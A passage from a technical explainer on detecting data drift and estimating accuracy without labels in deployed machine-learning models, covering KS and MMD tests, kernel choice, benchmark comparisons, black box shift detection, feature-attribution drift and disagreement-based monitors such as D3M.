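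Running a separate KS test on each variable has a related problem, since the Bonferroni correction gets stricter with every variable. With 100 cases on each side, detecting drift with a single test requires a gap of 0.19 between the two samples' cumulative distributions. With ten tests, at least one variable must show a gap of about 0.24, and with 784 tests the required gap is about 0.32.

The common remedy is to summarise each record in a few numbers and test those. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Random projection takes randomly weighted sums of the features. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress a record and rebuild it, and the compressed version can serve as the summary. A team can also use the outputs of the model it is monitoring, which depend mainly on features that matter for its task.

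Any summary gives the same values to many different records, so it will miss some drift. PCA, for instance, keeps the directions in which the reference data varies most, but drift may not show up in those directions.

### Choosing and combining kernels

The kernel's width has a similar effect, because it sets the scale of the differences the test is sensitive to. With a width of 20, records one unit apart have a similarity of 0.999 and records two units apart have 0.995, so the kernel barely distinguishes such records. With a width of 1, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.14.

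The median rule works well when the drift is on about the same scale as the overall spread of the data. In simulations of a related testing problem, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) found that the rule roughly matched the best of five fixed widths, while the smallest and largest widths lost power. A standard counterexample is Blobs, a set of well-separated clusters in which only the shape of each cluster differs between the samples. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) explains that this difference is on a smaller scale than the main variation. Most pairs of points come from different clusters, so the median rule picks a width that is too large to detect the difference.

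A team could try several widths and keep the one that separates the samples best, but it can't do this on the data it tests. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that the kernel would overfit and the test would raise far too many false alarms. A team can instead choose the kernel on one half of the data and test on the other. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) did this and got better results than the median rule on handwritten digits.

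Other methods keep all the data for the test and combine several kernels. MMDAgg runs a test with each kernel and, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes, raises an alarm if any of them passes a specially adjusted cut-off. MMD-FUSE instead merges the kernels' estimates into one statistic, a "soft maximum":

(1/λ) ln [average over kernels of exp(λ × estimate)]

As λ increases, the result moves from near the average of the estimates to near their maximum. With λ = 1, estimates of 1, 1 and 4 give 3.0, between their average of 2 and their maximum of 4. The reason for not using the plain maximum, according to *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), is that it rises as a team adds kernels, even irrelevant ones. A permutation test would still keep the false alarm rate correct, because the maximum rises in the shuffled data too. But this would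 also raise the threshold, making real drift harder to detect.

*DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that extra kernels can also hurt in other ways. On Blobs, some random subsets of five kernels had more power than the full set of 20. Another experiment paired one good kernel with each of three others. The best pair used a weaker partner that captured something different from the first kernel, while the strongest partner largely repeated what the first already captured. The third partner was even more different, but so weak that its pair did worst.

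Their method, also called DUAL, therefore accounts for the correlation between kernels. It trains a set of kernels on half the data and combines their estimates on the other half, giving less weight to evidence that several kernels share. It also drops any component that points in opposite directions in the two halves. DUAL had more power than MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE on all three of Zhou and colleagues' two-sample benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each. One benchmark compared real handwritten digits with generated ones, which is quite different from checking production logs for drift.

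*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) describes a newer test that avoids splitting the data. The test blends every reference record with every current record and adds random noise. One set of blends might be three-quarters reference and one-quarter current, and a second set the reverse. If both samples come from the same distribution, so do both sets of blends. The test measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets and uses a permutation test to set the threshold.

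The amount of noise plays much the same role as a kernel's width, so the test uses several amounts. For each one, it ranks the observed divergence among those from shuffled data, which puts all the noise levels on one scale. It then combines the ranks with a soft maximum. English and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays correct at any sample size. They also report that the test matches or beats leading kernel tests in their own experiments, but the paper is too new for anyone else to have checked this.

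### The 2019 comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) made the founding comparison of these methods for drift detection in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They left one set of images unchanged, altered another and recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

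The alterations covered a wide range:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotating, moving and enlarging the images, also at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier
- removing some or all images of one class
- combinations of image changes with a change in the mix of classes, including a set made up only of that one class

Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Rabanser and colleagues drew between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. They stopped at 1,000 images for MMD because of the computation it requires.

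They tested the raw pixels and several summaries. PCA, random projection and the autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers. They also summarized each image with a classifier trained on the original images, using either its softmax outputs (the ten class probabilities) or just its predicted class. For numerical summaries, they used either a KS test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or a single MMD test with a Gaussian kernel and the median rule. The table gives the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected.

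| Summary and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| PCA, KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Predicted class, chi-square | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Classifier of old and new data, binomial | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
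| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, but most of their advantage disappears if a team keeps only the predicted class. Rabanser and colleagues' domain classifier, which is trained to tell old data from new, detected few shifts in small samples.

Dimension reduction helped less consistently than the theory might suggest. With 100 images, an untrained autoencoder raised MMD's detection rate from 0.28 on raw pixels to 0.43. But for KS tests at the same sample size, PCA was no better than raw pixels and the autoencoder was slightly worse. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction.

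These averages cover shifts with very different detection rates. KS tests on softmax outputs had a detection rate of 0.54 for large shifts with 20 images and 0.82 with 100. For small shifts, the rate was 0.14 with 100 images and 0.54 with 10,000. For weak random noise, it was 0.10 with 10,000 images, not far above the 0.05 that a correct test would produce with no shift. When images of one class were removed, the rate rose from 0.07 with 100 images to 0.70 with 10,000.

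Shifts were also easier to detect when they affected a larger share of the images. With 100 images, the detection rate was 0.25 when a tenth were altered and 0.64 when all were. A lender or hospital where only a small group of cases changes can expect a rate closer to 0.25.

These rates depend on which shifts Rabanser and colleagues chose, so 0.47 is not the chance that a monitor will detect the next real shift. The figure for each type of shift comes from only 30 runs (two image collections, three proportions and five splits), so small differences between types mean little.

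### What later comparisons changed

Kübler and colleagues repeated the benchmark in 2022 with newer tests. For the domain classifier, they replaced the fixed neural network with software that tries many kinds of model and combines the best ones. They also added MMDAgg and a version of MMD that learns its kernel with a neural network.

| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
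| Softmax outputs, KS (2019) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Domain classifier, fixed network, accuracy (2019) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Domain classifier, automated, accuracy | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Domain classifier, automated, probabilities | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| MMDAgg | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The domain classifier's poor result in 2019 was therefore mostly due to a poorly trained network, not the method. Better training doubled its detection rate at 100 images, and using probabilities instead of accuracy raised it a little more. MMDAgg at 100 images matched the best single-kernel MMD result from 2019 without needing an autoencoder.

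With samples of 20 to 1,000 images, none of the newer tests beat the softmax test by more than one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours softmax, because its outputs came from a model trained on at least 40,000 labelled images, while the domain classifier had only half of each small sample to learn from. A team with a trained model already has this advantage.

Tests on softmax outputs can miss drift that tests on raw pixels detect, and the reverse, so the choice between them depends on which kind of drift a team wants to catch. Kübler and colleagues ran their automated test on both. With 10,000 images, it detected weak random noise in 80% of runs on the pixels and 3% on the softmax outputs. With 200 images, it detected a combination of image changes and missing digits in 53% of runs on the pixels and 80% on the softmax outputs.

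All these results come from images. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested similar methods on the Adult Income data, a table of census records with 14 variables. Singh raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days, and ran each detector daily. KS tests detected the drift on up to 90% of days. A domain classifier detected it on at most 46%, and MMD with its default kernel almost never detected it.

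This is weak evidence against MMD in general. Only one variable changed, which is the ideal case for separate KS tests. Singh also doesn't list rescaling among the data preparation steps, and one of the 14 variables is a census weight that can exceed a million. Without rescaling, a 20-year change in age makes almost no difference to the distance between two people. MMD also raised false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 days in 30, when a 5% test should raise about 1.5, so something in the set-up probably made it too strict. Still, many teams will use the default settings, which here would have missed a 20-year jump in customers' ages.

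### Two detections that did no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on the unaltered MNIST data. The tests found a shift between the training and test images, which researchers normally treat as samples from the same distribution.

To find out why, Rabanser and colleagues looked at the images that the domain classifier rated most unusual, and many of them were sixes. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and centred. A KS test comparing the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ corrected for 784 pixels. The difference was real, but their check for harmful shifts classed it as harmless, and a person would hardly notice it.

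The other case used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues put the views from 0 to 175 degrees in the reference sample and those from 180 to 355 degrees in the current sample. The tests detected the difference, and correctly found none when the same photographs were shuffled across the two samples. Yet the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones, so retraining it in response to the alarm would not have helped.

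## Drift in the model's predictions

A model's outputs are often the easiest thing to test for drift because they reduce each record to a class or a few numbers. They also depend only on the features the model uses, which probably helps explain why softmax outputs did well in the 2019 comparison. If the team can assume label shift, it can also use the predictions to estimate how common each true class has become.

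### What teams track

The simplest quantity to track is the share of cases that the model puts in each class, such as the share of loan applicants it rates as high risk. A histogram of the model's scores keeps more detail. If the model starts predicting a 30% default risk for every applicant it used to put at 15%, the share above a 10% cut-off stays the same, but the histogram changes.

Some teams also track mean confidence, the average probability a model gives to its predicted class. A two-class model is 90% confident whether it gives an applicant a 90% or a 10% chance of default, so mean confidence can stay at 90% while the share of predicted defaulters rises from 20% to 80%. Mean confidence is more useful for estimating accuracy than for detecting drift in predictions, but estimating accuracy requires further assumptions.

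These summaries take little storage. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that can track a mean by storing only a count and a running total. Adding the counts and totals from several machines or hours gives the exact overall mean, but histograms need an approximation. Capturing the model's inputs and outputs changed processor and memory use by less than 1%.

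### Black box shift detection

If the model is fixed, any real change in the distribution of its predictions means that the inputs have changed. Black box shift detection, the method Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws a more specific conclusion from three assumptions:

- P(x|y) is the same in both samples, which is the label-shift assumption.
- Every class in the current data also occurs in the reference data.
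- The model's confusion matrix is invertible.

The confusion matrix shows how often the model gives each prediction for each true class. With two classes, the matrix is determined by the true positive rate (the share of positives that the model flags as positive) and the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it flags as positive). The matrix is invertible if these two rates differ.

Write ŷ for the prediction, P for the reference distribution and Q for the current one. The prediction depends only on x, and under label shift each true class still produces the same mix of x. A fixed model therefore makes each prediction as often as before within each true class, so Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y). Adding up over the true classes gives

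Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ|y) Q(y)

The team can measure P(ŷ|y) on labelled reference data and read Q(ŷ) from its logs, so only the current label shares Q(y) are unknown. There is one equation per class, and the equations have exactly one solution if the matrix of P(ŷ|y) values is invertible. If Q(ŷ) has not changed, that solution is still the old label shares. Any change in the label shares must therefore also change Q(ŷ).

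Suppose a clinic's model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. In the reference period 20% of patients have pneumonia, so the model flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 34%, of them all. Later it flags 55%. If s is the new share with pneumonia, then

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55

s = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

The share of patients with pneumonia has risen from 20% to 50%. The share the model flags rose by only 21 percentage points because each extra percentage point of patients with pneumonia adds 0.7 points to the flagged share.

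The clinic can then retrain the model on its old labelled records, weighting each pneumonia case by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and every other case by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Lipton and colleagues suggest doing this only after a test has detected a shift, because the correction can make a classifier worse when nothing has changed.

The estimate is less precise when the model is worse at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from the rest. With 400 current patients and known error rates, the 95% confidence interval for the new share runs from about 43% to 57%. A poor model that flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 50% of the rest would also flag 55% of patients if half had pneumonia. But the clinic would then divide by the difference between those two rates, 0.1, instead of 0.7, and the interval would run from about 1% to 99%.

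If the model never predicts a rare class, the matrix also can't be inverted. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's class probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging some classes.

The detection method was tested on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from one sample and using a KS test to compare the classifier's outputs on the two samples. The false alarm rate matched the chosen level. When half the fives were missing, the test had more power than a kernel test on the images and almost as much as a test on the true labels. Training the classifier for longer increased the test's power. But removing fives does not change how the remaining digits look, so the label-shift assumption held by design.

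### When the label-shift assumption fails

Now suppose the share of patients with pneumonia stays at 20%, but a new X-ray machine makes healthy lungs look cloudier. The false positive rate rises to 46.25%, and the model again flags 55% of patients, so the calculation still gives a pneumonia share of 50%.

Two changes can also cancel out. Suppose pneumonia doubles to 40% of patients, but the new cases are fainter on X-rays and the true positive rate falls to 55%. The model then flags 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 34% of patients, the same as before.

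| | True share with pneumonia | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flagged | Inferred share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 90% | 20% | 34% | 20% | 82% |
| Label shift | 50% | 90% | 20% | 55% | 50% | 85% |
| New machine | 20% | 90% | 46.25% | 55% | 50% | 61% |
| More but fainter cases | 40% | 55% | 20% | 34% | 20% | 70% |

The label shift and the new machine give the same flagged share, but accuracy is 85% after the label shift and 61% with the new machine. If the clinic retrained the model after the machine change as though half its patients had pneumonia, the model would probably flag even more healthy people. When cases become more common but fainter, missed cases rise from 2% to 18% of all patients, yet the flagged share does not change. A score histogram might reveal this if the faint cases get middling scores.

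Lipton and colleagues describe a way to check the assumption by applying the inferred weights to the labelled reference records and testing whether the weighted inputs match the current ones, for example with a kernel test. Suppose 70% of patients with pneumonia in the reference data have a fever, compared with 10% of those without it, so 22% of all patients have one. If the share of patients with pneumonia has risen to 50% and P(x|y) is unchanged, 40% of current patients should have a fever. If the figure is still 22%, label shift is the wrong explanation.

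The check would not help the invented lender, whose single yes-or-no input fits label shift and covariate shift equally well.

### What predictions leave out

A prediction monitor avoids some needless alarms because it ignores changes in features that the model does not use. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model on three random variables, where the true answer depended only on the first two. They shifted the third by one standard deviation. With 50,000 cases in each sample, a KS test detected the change in that input but found no change in the predictions.

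However, a feature that the model does not use may still affect the true answer. Suppose a lender's model does not use an applicant's employer, and many new applicants work for a company that is about to close. Their predicted risks may look the same as everyone else's even though their actual risk is much higher. Predictions also stay the same under concept drift.

Changes in features that the model does use can also cancel out. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, the model adds two variables. At first x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and then the two ranges swap. The predictions have the same distribution before and after the swap, with values from 1 to 3 and a peak at 2.

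### Drift in feature attributions

A change in the distribution of predictions does not show which inputs caused it. *ShapShift* (2026) splits a change in a model's average prediction into contributions from changes in the shares of different subgroups. For one loan-approval model, the largest contributor to a rise in the average was a fall in the share of working people earning under $50,000.

Feature attributions do something similar for a single prediction. They divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The usual method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a feature in a two-variable model, the Shapley value averages how much the expected prediction changes when that feature becomes known first and when it becomes known second. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution for feature j is

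Sⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's coefficient and μⱼ is its reference mean.

In the example with swapped ranges, the reference means of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 1.5. Before the swap, both attributions lie between −0.5 and 0.5. After it, the attribution for x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the attribution for x₂ between −1.5 and −0.5. The attributions therefore show a change that does not appear in the predictions. They must also change whenever the distribution of predictions changes, because a record's attributions add up to its prediction minus the reference average. A feature the model does not use has an attribution of zero, so drift in that feature raises no alarm.

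Nigenda and colleagues monitor attributions by ranking the features. Their service compares the ranking on current data with the reference ranking, using a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

Here a(f) is a feature's attribution score on the reference data, fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th on those data, and f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th now. The service raises an alert below 0.9.

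Suppose income, debts and age have reference scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Swapping income and debts lowers NDCG to 0.91, which doesn't trigger an alert, while reversing the whole order lowers it to 0.81, which does. NDCG stays at 1 if the attributions change in size but not in order. If the score is the average size of an attribution, NDCG would also miss the swapped ranges, because the two features then have equal reference scores and their order doesn't affect the result.

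*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) detects drift by comparing feature attributions. The method calculates them for held-out reference records and for current records, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The measure of drift is the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random current record above a random reference one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' attributions have changed.

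Mougan Navarro tested the detector in two settings. In the first, synthetic variables became increasingly correlated while each kept the same distribution. In the second, the model predicted income from census records, and a growing share of the records came from an ethnic group missing from the training data. The table shows the linear correlation between each drift measure and the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one sample into the other.

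| Drift measure | Changing correlation | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attributions, NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Predictions, KS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
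| Inputs, KS | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The attribution classifier did well throughout, but it was only slightly better than the best prediction measure, and KS tests on the inputs matched it on the census data. The KS tests failed in the first setting because they check each variable separately. The input classifier also failed there, but another type of classifier may have succeeded. If it was a logistic regression too, it would have had difficulty detecting a change in correlation that leaves every average the same.

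A linear relationship with the size of a shift is also an odd criterion for judging an alarm, because a measure can rise steadily with shift size and still detect small shifts late or raise many false alarms. These correlations measure neither detection delay nor the false alarm rate. The results suggest that attributions describe a shift well, but they are weak evidence that a team would catch more drift by switching to them.

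The detector's sensitivity also depends on the monitored model. In further experiments with unfamiliar groups, Mougan Navarro found that the shift did not affect very shallow decision trees, while the attributions of more complex models changed more.

Concept drift remains undetectable without labels. Mougan Navarro shows that attributions differ between a model trained on the old labels and one trained on the new labels, but this comparison requires the new labels. If the model and inputs stay the same, so do the attributions, even when the correct labels change. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, also found on fraud data that explanations with a stable structure were not necessarily faithful to the model's decisions.

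### Attributions as an early warning

Nigenda and colleagues suggest that attribution drift can give early warning of falling accuracy. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested this on models that classify graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Each model produced a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time, and the researchers recorded whether the attribution alarm came before the actual rate collapsed.

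The models could recognise a positive graph from either of two patterns of edges. The gradual shifts weakened one pattern first and the other later. As the first pattern faded, a model could switch to the second and still answer correctly, but the switch changed its attributions.

Across 30 runs of each kind of shift, the main attribution measure gave a median of 13 steps' warning when the shift removed nodes and 9 when it thinned out edges. When the shift rewired edges through new nodes, the alarm came 14 steps too late. A second measure, which Szandala and Raczkowski added after seeing this failure, gave advance warning. There was no useful warning when both patterns disappeared at once.

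Early warning also depended on what the model had learned. Twelve of the 30 models could not classify well enough from the second pattern alone, and their alarms typically came 3.5 steps after the collapse.

The main attribution measure raised no alarms when the number of background edges grew, even though coverage collapsed in all 30 runs. The second measure did detect the change, and MMD on the number of edges at each node, an input test, raised an alarm in almost every run. When both methods were set to give no false alarms on a harmless change, the input test gave more advance warning than the main attribution measure, with a median of 8 steps compared with 3. But at its default threshold, the input test raised false alarms in 87% of harmless runs. The models' own uncertainty gave no advance warning at any threshold.

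On real transaction networks, Szandala and Raczkowski's main attribution measure detected an artificial, gradual shift in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before the harm began, and raised no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. But none of the label-free measures they tried, including this one, gave advance warning of a real market's sudden shutdown.

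## Whether a detected change harms accuracy

None of these tests can show whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose an online shop uses a customer's address and basket to predict whether they will choose courier A or courier B. The model is right 90% of the time because most customers choose whichever courier is cheaper in their area. Then the couriers swap prices, and every customer who would have chosen one now chooses the other. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. This is concept drift in which only the relationship between the inputs and the customers' choices has changed, so the inputs, predictions and feature attributions have the same distributions as before. The true values of PSI, the KS gap and MMD are therefore all zero, and collecting more unlabelled data would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

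A detectable change can also do little or no harm to accuracy, as with the leaning sixes in MNIST and the new camera angles in COIL-100. In a more extreme case, the shop replaces its website software, which changes a version number stored with every order. A classifier could then tell old orders from new ones perfectly, but a courier model that ignores the version number would still be right 90% of the time.

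A shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk, meaning its expected loss on the new data, and benign if it does not. When the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right answer, the risk is the error rate.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the exact reference distribution of inputs and labels, and the current distribution of inputs, is not enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. Doing so also requires assumptions that leave only one possible P(y|x) for the current data.

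To see why, suppose a method could give the accuracy of any classifier. A team could use it to compare two classifiers that differ on only one kind of input, and the more accurate one would give the usual right answer for that input. By repeating this for every kind of input, the team would find the best predictor without labels. Garg and colleagues therefore conclude that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best predictor.

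The team can estimate the model's current accuracy if it assumes either covariate shift or label shift. It reweights its labelled reference cases and recalculates the model's accuracy on them. Under covariate shift, the weight is the input's current probability divided by its reference probability, so every kind of current input must also occur in the reference data. Under label shift, the weight is the same ratio for the label.

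The two assumptions can give very different accuracies from the same logs. When the clinic's pneumonia model went from flagging 34% of patients to flagging 55%, its accuracy under label shift was 85%. If we assume covariate shift instead, and the mix of patients within the flagged and unflagged groups has not changed, the model is still right about 53% of the patients it flags and 97% of the others, as it was in the reference period. Its accuracy is then 0.55 × 0.53 + 0.45 × 0.97, or 73%.

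*Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) describes a related approach, which first finds ranges of input values where the model makes significantly more errors than average. It then tests whether these "weak slices" make up a larger share of the current data. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of the records in a slice and 5% of the rest. If the slice grows from 10% to 20% of all records, the overall error rate rises from 8.5% to 12%.

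This method ignores drift where the model does well, which should prevent some needless alarms. But it assumes that errors stay where they were, so it would miss a new weakness elsewhere. Ackerman and colleagues also point out that slices can overlap. If the overlap shrinks, every slice can grow even though the total number of errors falls. They think this is unlikely when there are many slices.

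### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident about clear images and 60% confident about blurred ones, and these figures match how often it is right. If half the images are blurred, its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. If the share of blurred images rises to 80%, both fall to 66%.

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in this way is calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, so teams usually correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the softmax's input scores by a number T. With T = 2, a two-class model's confidence of 95% becomes 81%. To estimate accuracy, the team can choose T so that the model's average confidence on labelled reference data equals its measured accuracy on that data.

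However, the estimate depends on the model being calibrated on the current data. If the blurring gets worse and the model is right about only 40% of blurred images while still 60% confident, its overall accuracy falls to 50%, but the estimate stays at 66%.

Calibration can fail even if P(y|x) stays the same, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that it often does under covariate shift. This can happen because calibration is an average over all inputs with the same score. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every patient in two equally large groups, and is right about 95% of one group and 65% of the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. If only the second group comes to the clinic, confidence stays at 80% while accuracy falls to 65%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse under shift even where the model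 kept some of its accuracy.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need the confidence values to be right. The team running the model uses labelled reference data to set a threshold so that the share of cases scoring below it equals the model's error rate. The estimated error rate on current data is the share of cases that score below the same threshold. If the model was wrong about 100 of 1,000 reference cases, the threshold is set so that 100 of the 1,000 score below it. If 250 of 1,000 current cases score below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

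The model may get some of the cases below the threshold right. If 60 of the 100 are errors and 40 are right answers, for example, another 40 errors lie above the threshold. The estimate is exact as long as these two groups stay equal in size. ATC still works if the model is consistently overconfident, because the threshold rises along with the scores. It fails if the model makes many confident mistakes on a new kind of input.

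In tests on image and language data, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The shifts included artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old datasets and new subpopulations. They chose the threshold on reference data and found it worked "remarkably well" on the shifted data, but their theorem means it cannot work for every shift. In the courier example, ATC would still estimate accuracy at 90%.

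Rare classes also make a model's confidence harder to correct. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, explain that a model trained on few examples of a disease often mistakes sick patients for healthy ones but rarely the reverse. This makes it too confident when it predicts "healthy" and not confident enough when it predicts "diseased", and a single temperature can't correct both errors.

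Suppose a model calls 900 scans healthy with 95% confidence, and 90% of those predictions are correct. It calls another 100 diseased with 70% confidence, and 95% of those are correct. Its accuracy is 90.5%, and its average confidence is 92.5%. The temperature that closes this gap lowers the two confidence levels to about 93% and 68%, which moves the second further from its actual accuracy of 95%. At a hospital where the model calls half the scans diseased, the accuracy estimated from average confidence would be about 80%, but the true accuracy would be 92.5% if each kind of prediction were still correct as often as before.

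MOVAL, a tool from Li and colleagues, fits separate parameters for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity. If a calibrated model flags 100 patients with an 80% probability of disease each and gives another 900 a probability of 2%, it should catch about 80 cases and miss about 18, a sensitivity of 82%. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, Li and colleagues report that MOVAL's estimation error was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods for real-world classification, and more than 50% lower for marking regions in images. Most of these tests involved changes in how the images were acquired. MOVAL still fits its parameters to labelled reference data, so it too relies on calibration still holding on new data.

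### Disagreement between equally good models

Another approach compares the deployed model with other models that fit the reference data about as well. If two models disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set.
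2. Take a batch of held-out reference records and draw many sets of predictions for it. Find how often each set differs from the model's own predictions, and keep the highest rate.
3. Repeat this for many reference batches, to learn how high the maximum gets when nothing has changed.
4. Do the same for a batch of current records, and raise an alarm if its maximum exceeds, say, the 90th percentile of the reference values.

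The monitor needs neither labels nor the training data once the model is in use.

The theory behind D3M covers two-class models and assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift "deteriorating" if some other model does well on the reference data but disagrees with the deployed model more often on the current data. They prove that, with enough training data, an idealised version of D3M keeps its false alarm rate close to the chosen level when the shift is not deteriorating.

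If accuracy has fallen, such a model must exist, because the correct labelling rule would qualify (the proof assumes that the family of models contains it). But such a model can also exist when accuracy hasn't fallen. If it and the deployed model disagree on 30% of new cases, the deployed model could be wrong about all of them or none.

Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement would prove that accuracy has fallen, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least 2κ, where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two input distributions. This distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ. The guarantee against false alarms therefore does not cover every benign shift. A shift that makes other models disagree counts as deteriorating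 even if the deployed model is still right.

This matters most for flexible models. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the model family is very complex, most shifts count as deteriorating. The monitor can also miss harmful shifts. If equally good models already disagree a lot on the reference data, a harmful shift may not raise the maximum disagreement, and the monitor then detects it little more often than it raises a false alarm. Training the deployed model better helps, because fewer alternatives can match it.

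In practice, D3M is also closer to a confidence method than its theory suggests. Because the final layer alone produced too little variety, Nguyen and colleagues draw each predicted class at random from the model's temperature-adjusted probabilities. If the adjusted probability of the model's chosen class is 70%, about 30% of the draws will disagree with it. A model that is confidently wrong about new data will therefore produce little disagreement.

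Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where researchers already knew that accuracy falls. The heart disease data covers patients from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, with images collected in a subtly different way. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at the 10% significance level, using 10 or 50 new cases.

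| Method | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Classifier of old and new data | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
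| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the original training data because it trains new models during monitoring. On CIFAR-10.1 with 50 images, the two disagreement methods detected most of the shifts, while the three ordinary drift tests did about as well as chance. This is good evidence that disagreement can detect harmful changes too subtle for an ordinary test on a small sample.

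The advantage is less clear on the heart disease data, where the classifier trained to distinguish old data from new did best with 50 patients. D3M's results there also varied widely between training runs, with an average of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Because all three shifts were harmful, these tests can't show whether D3M avoids alarms on benign shifts.

### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

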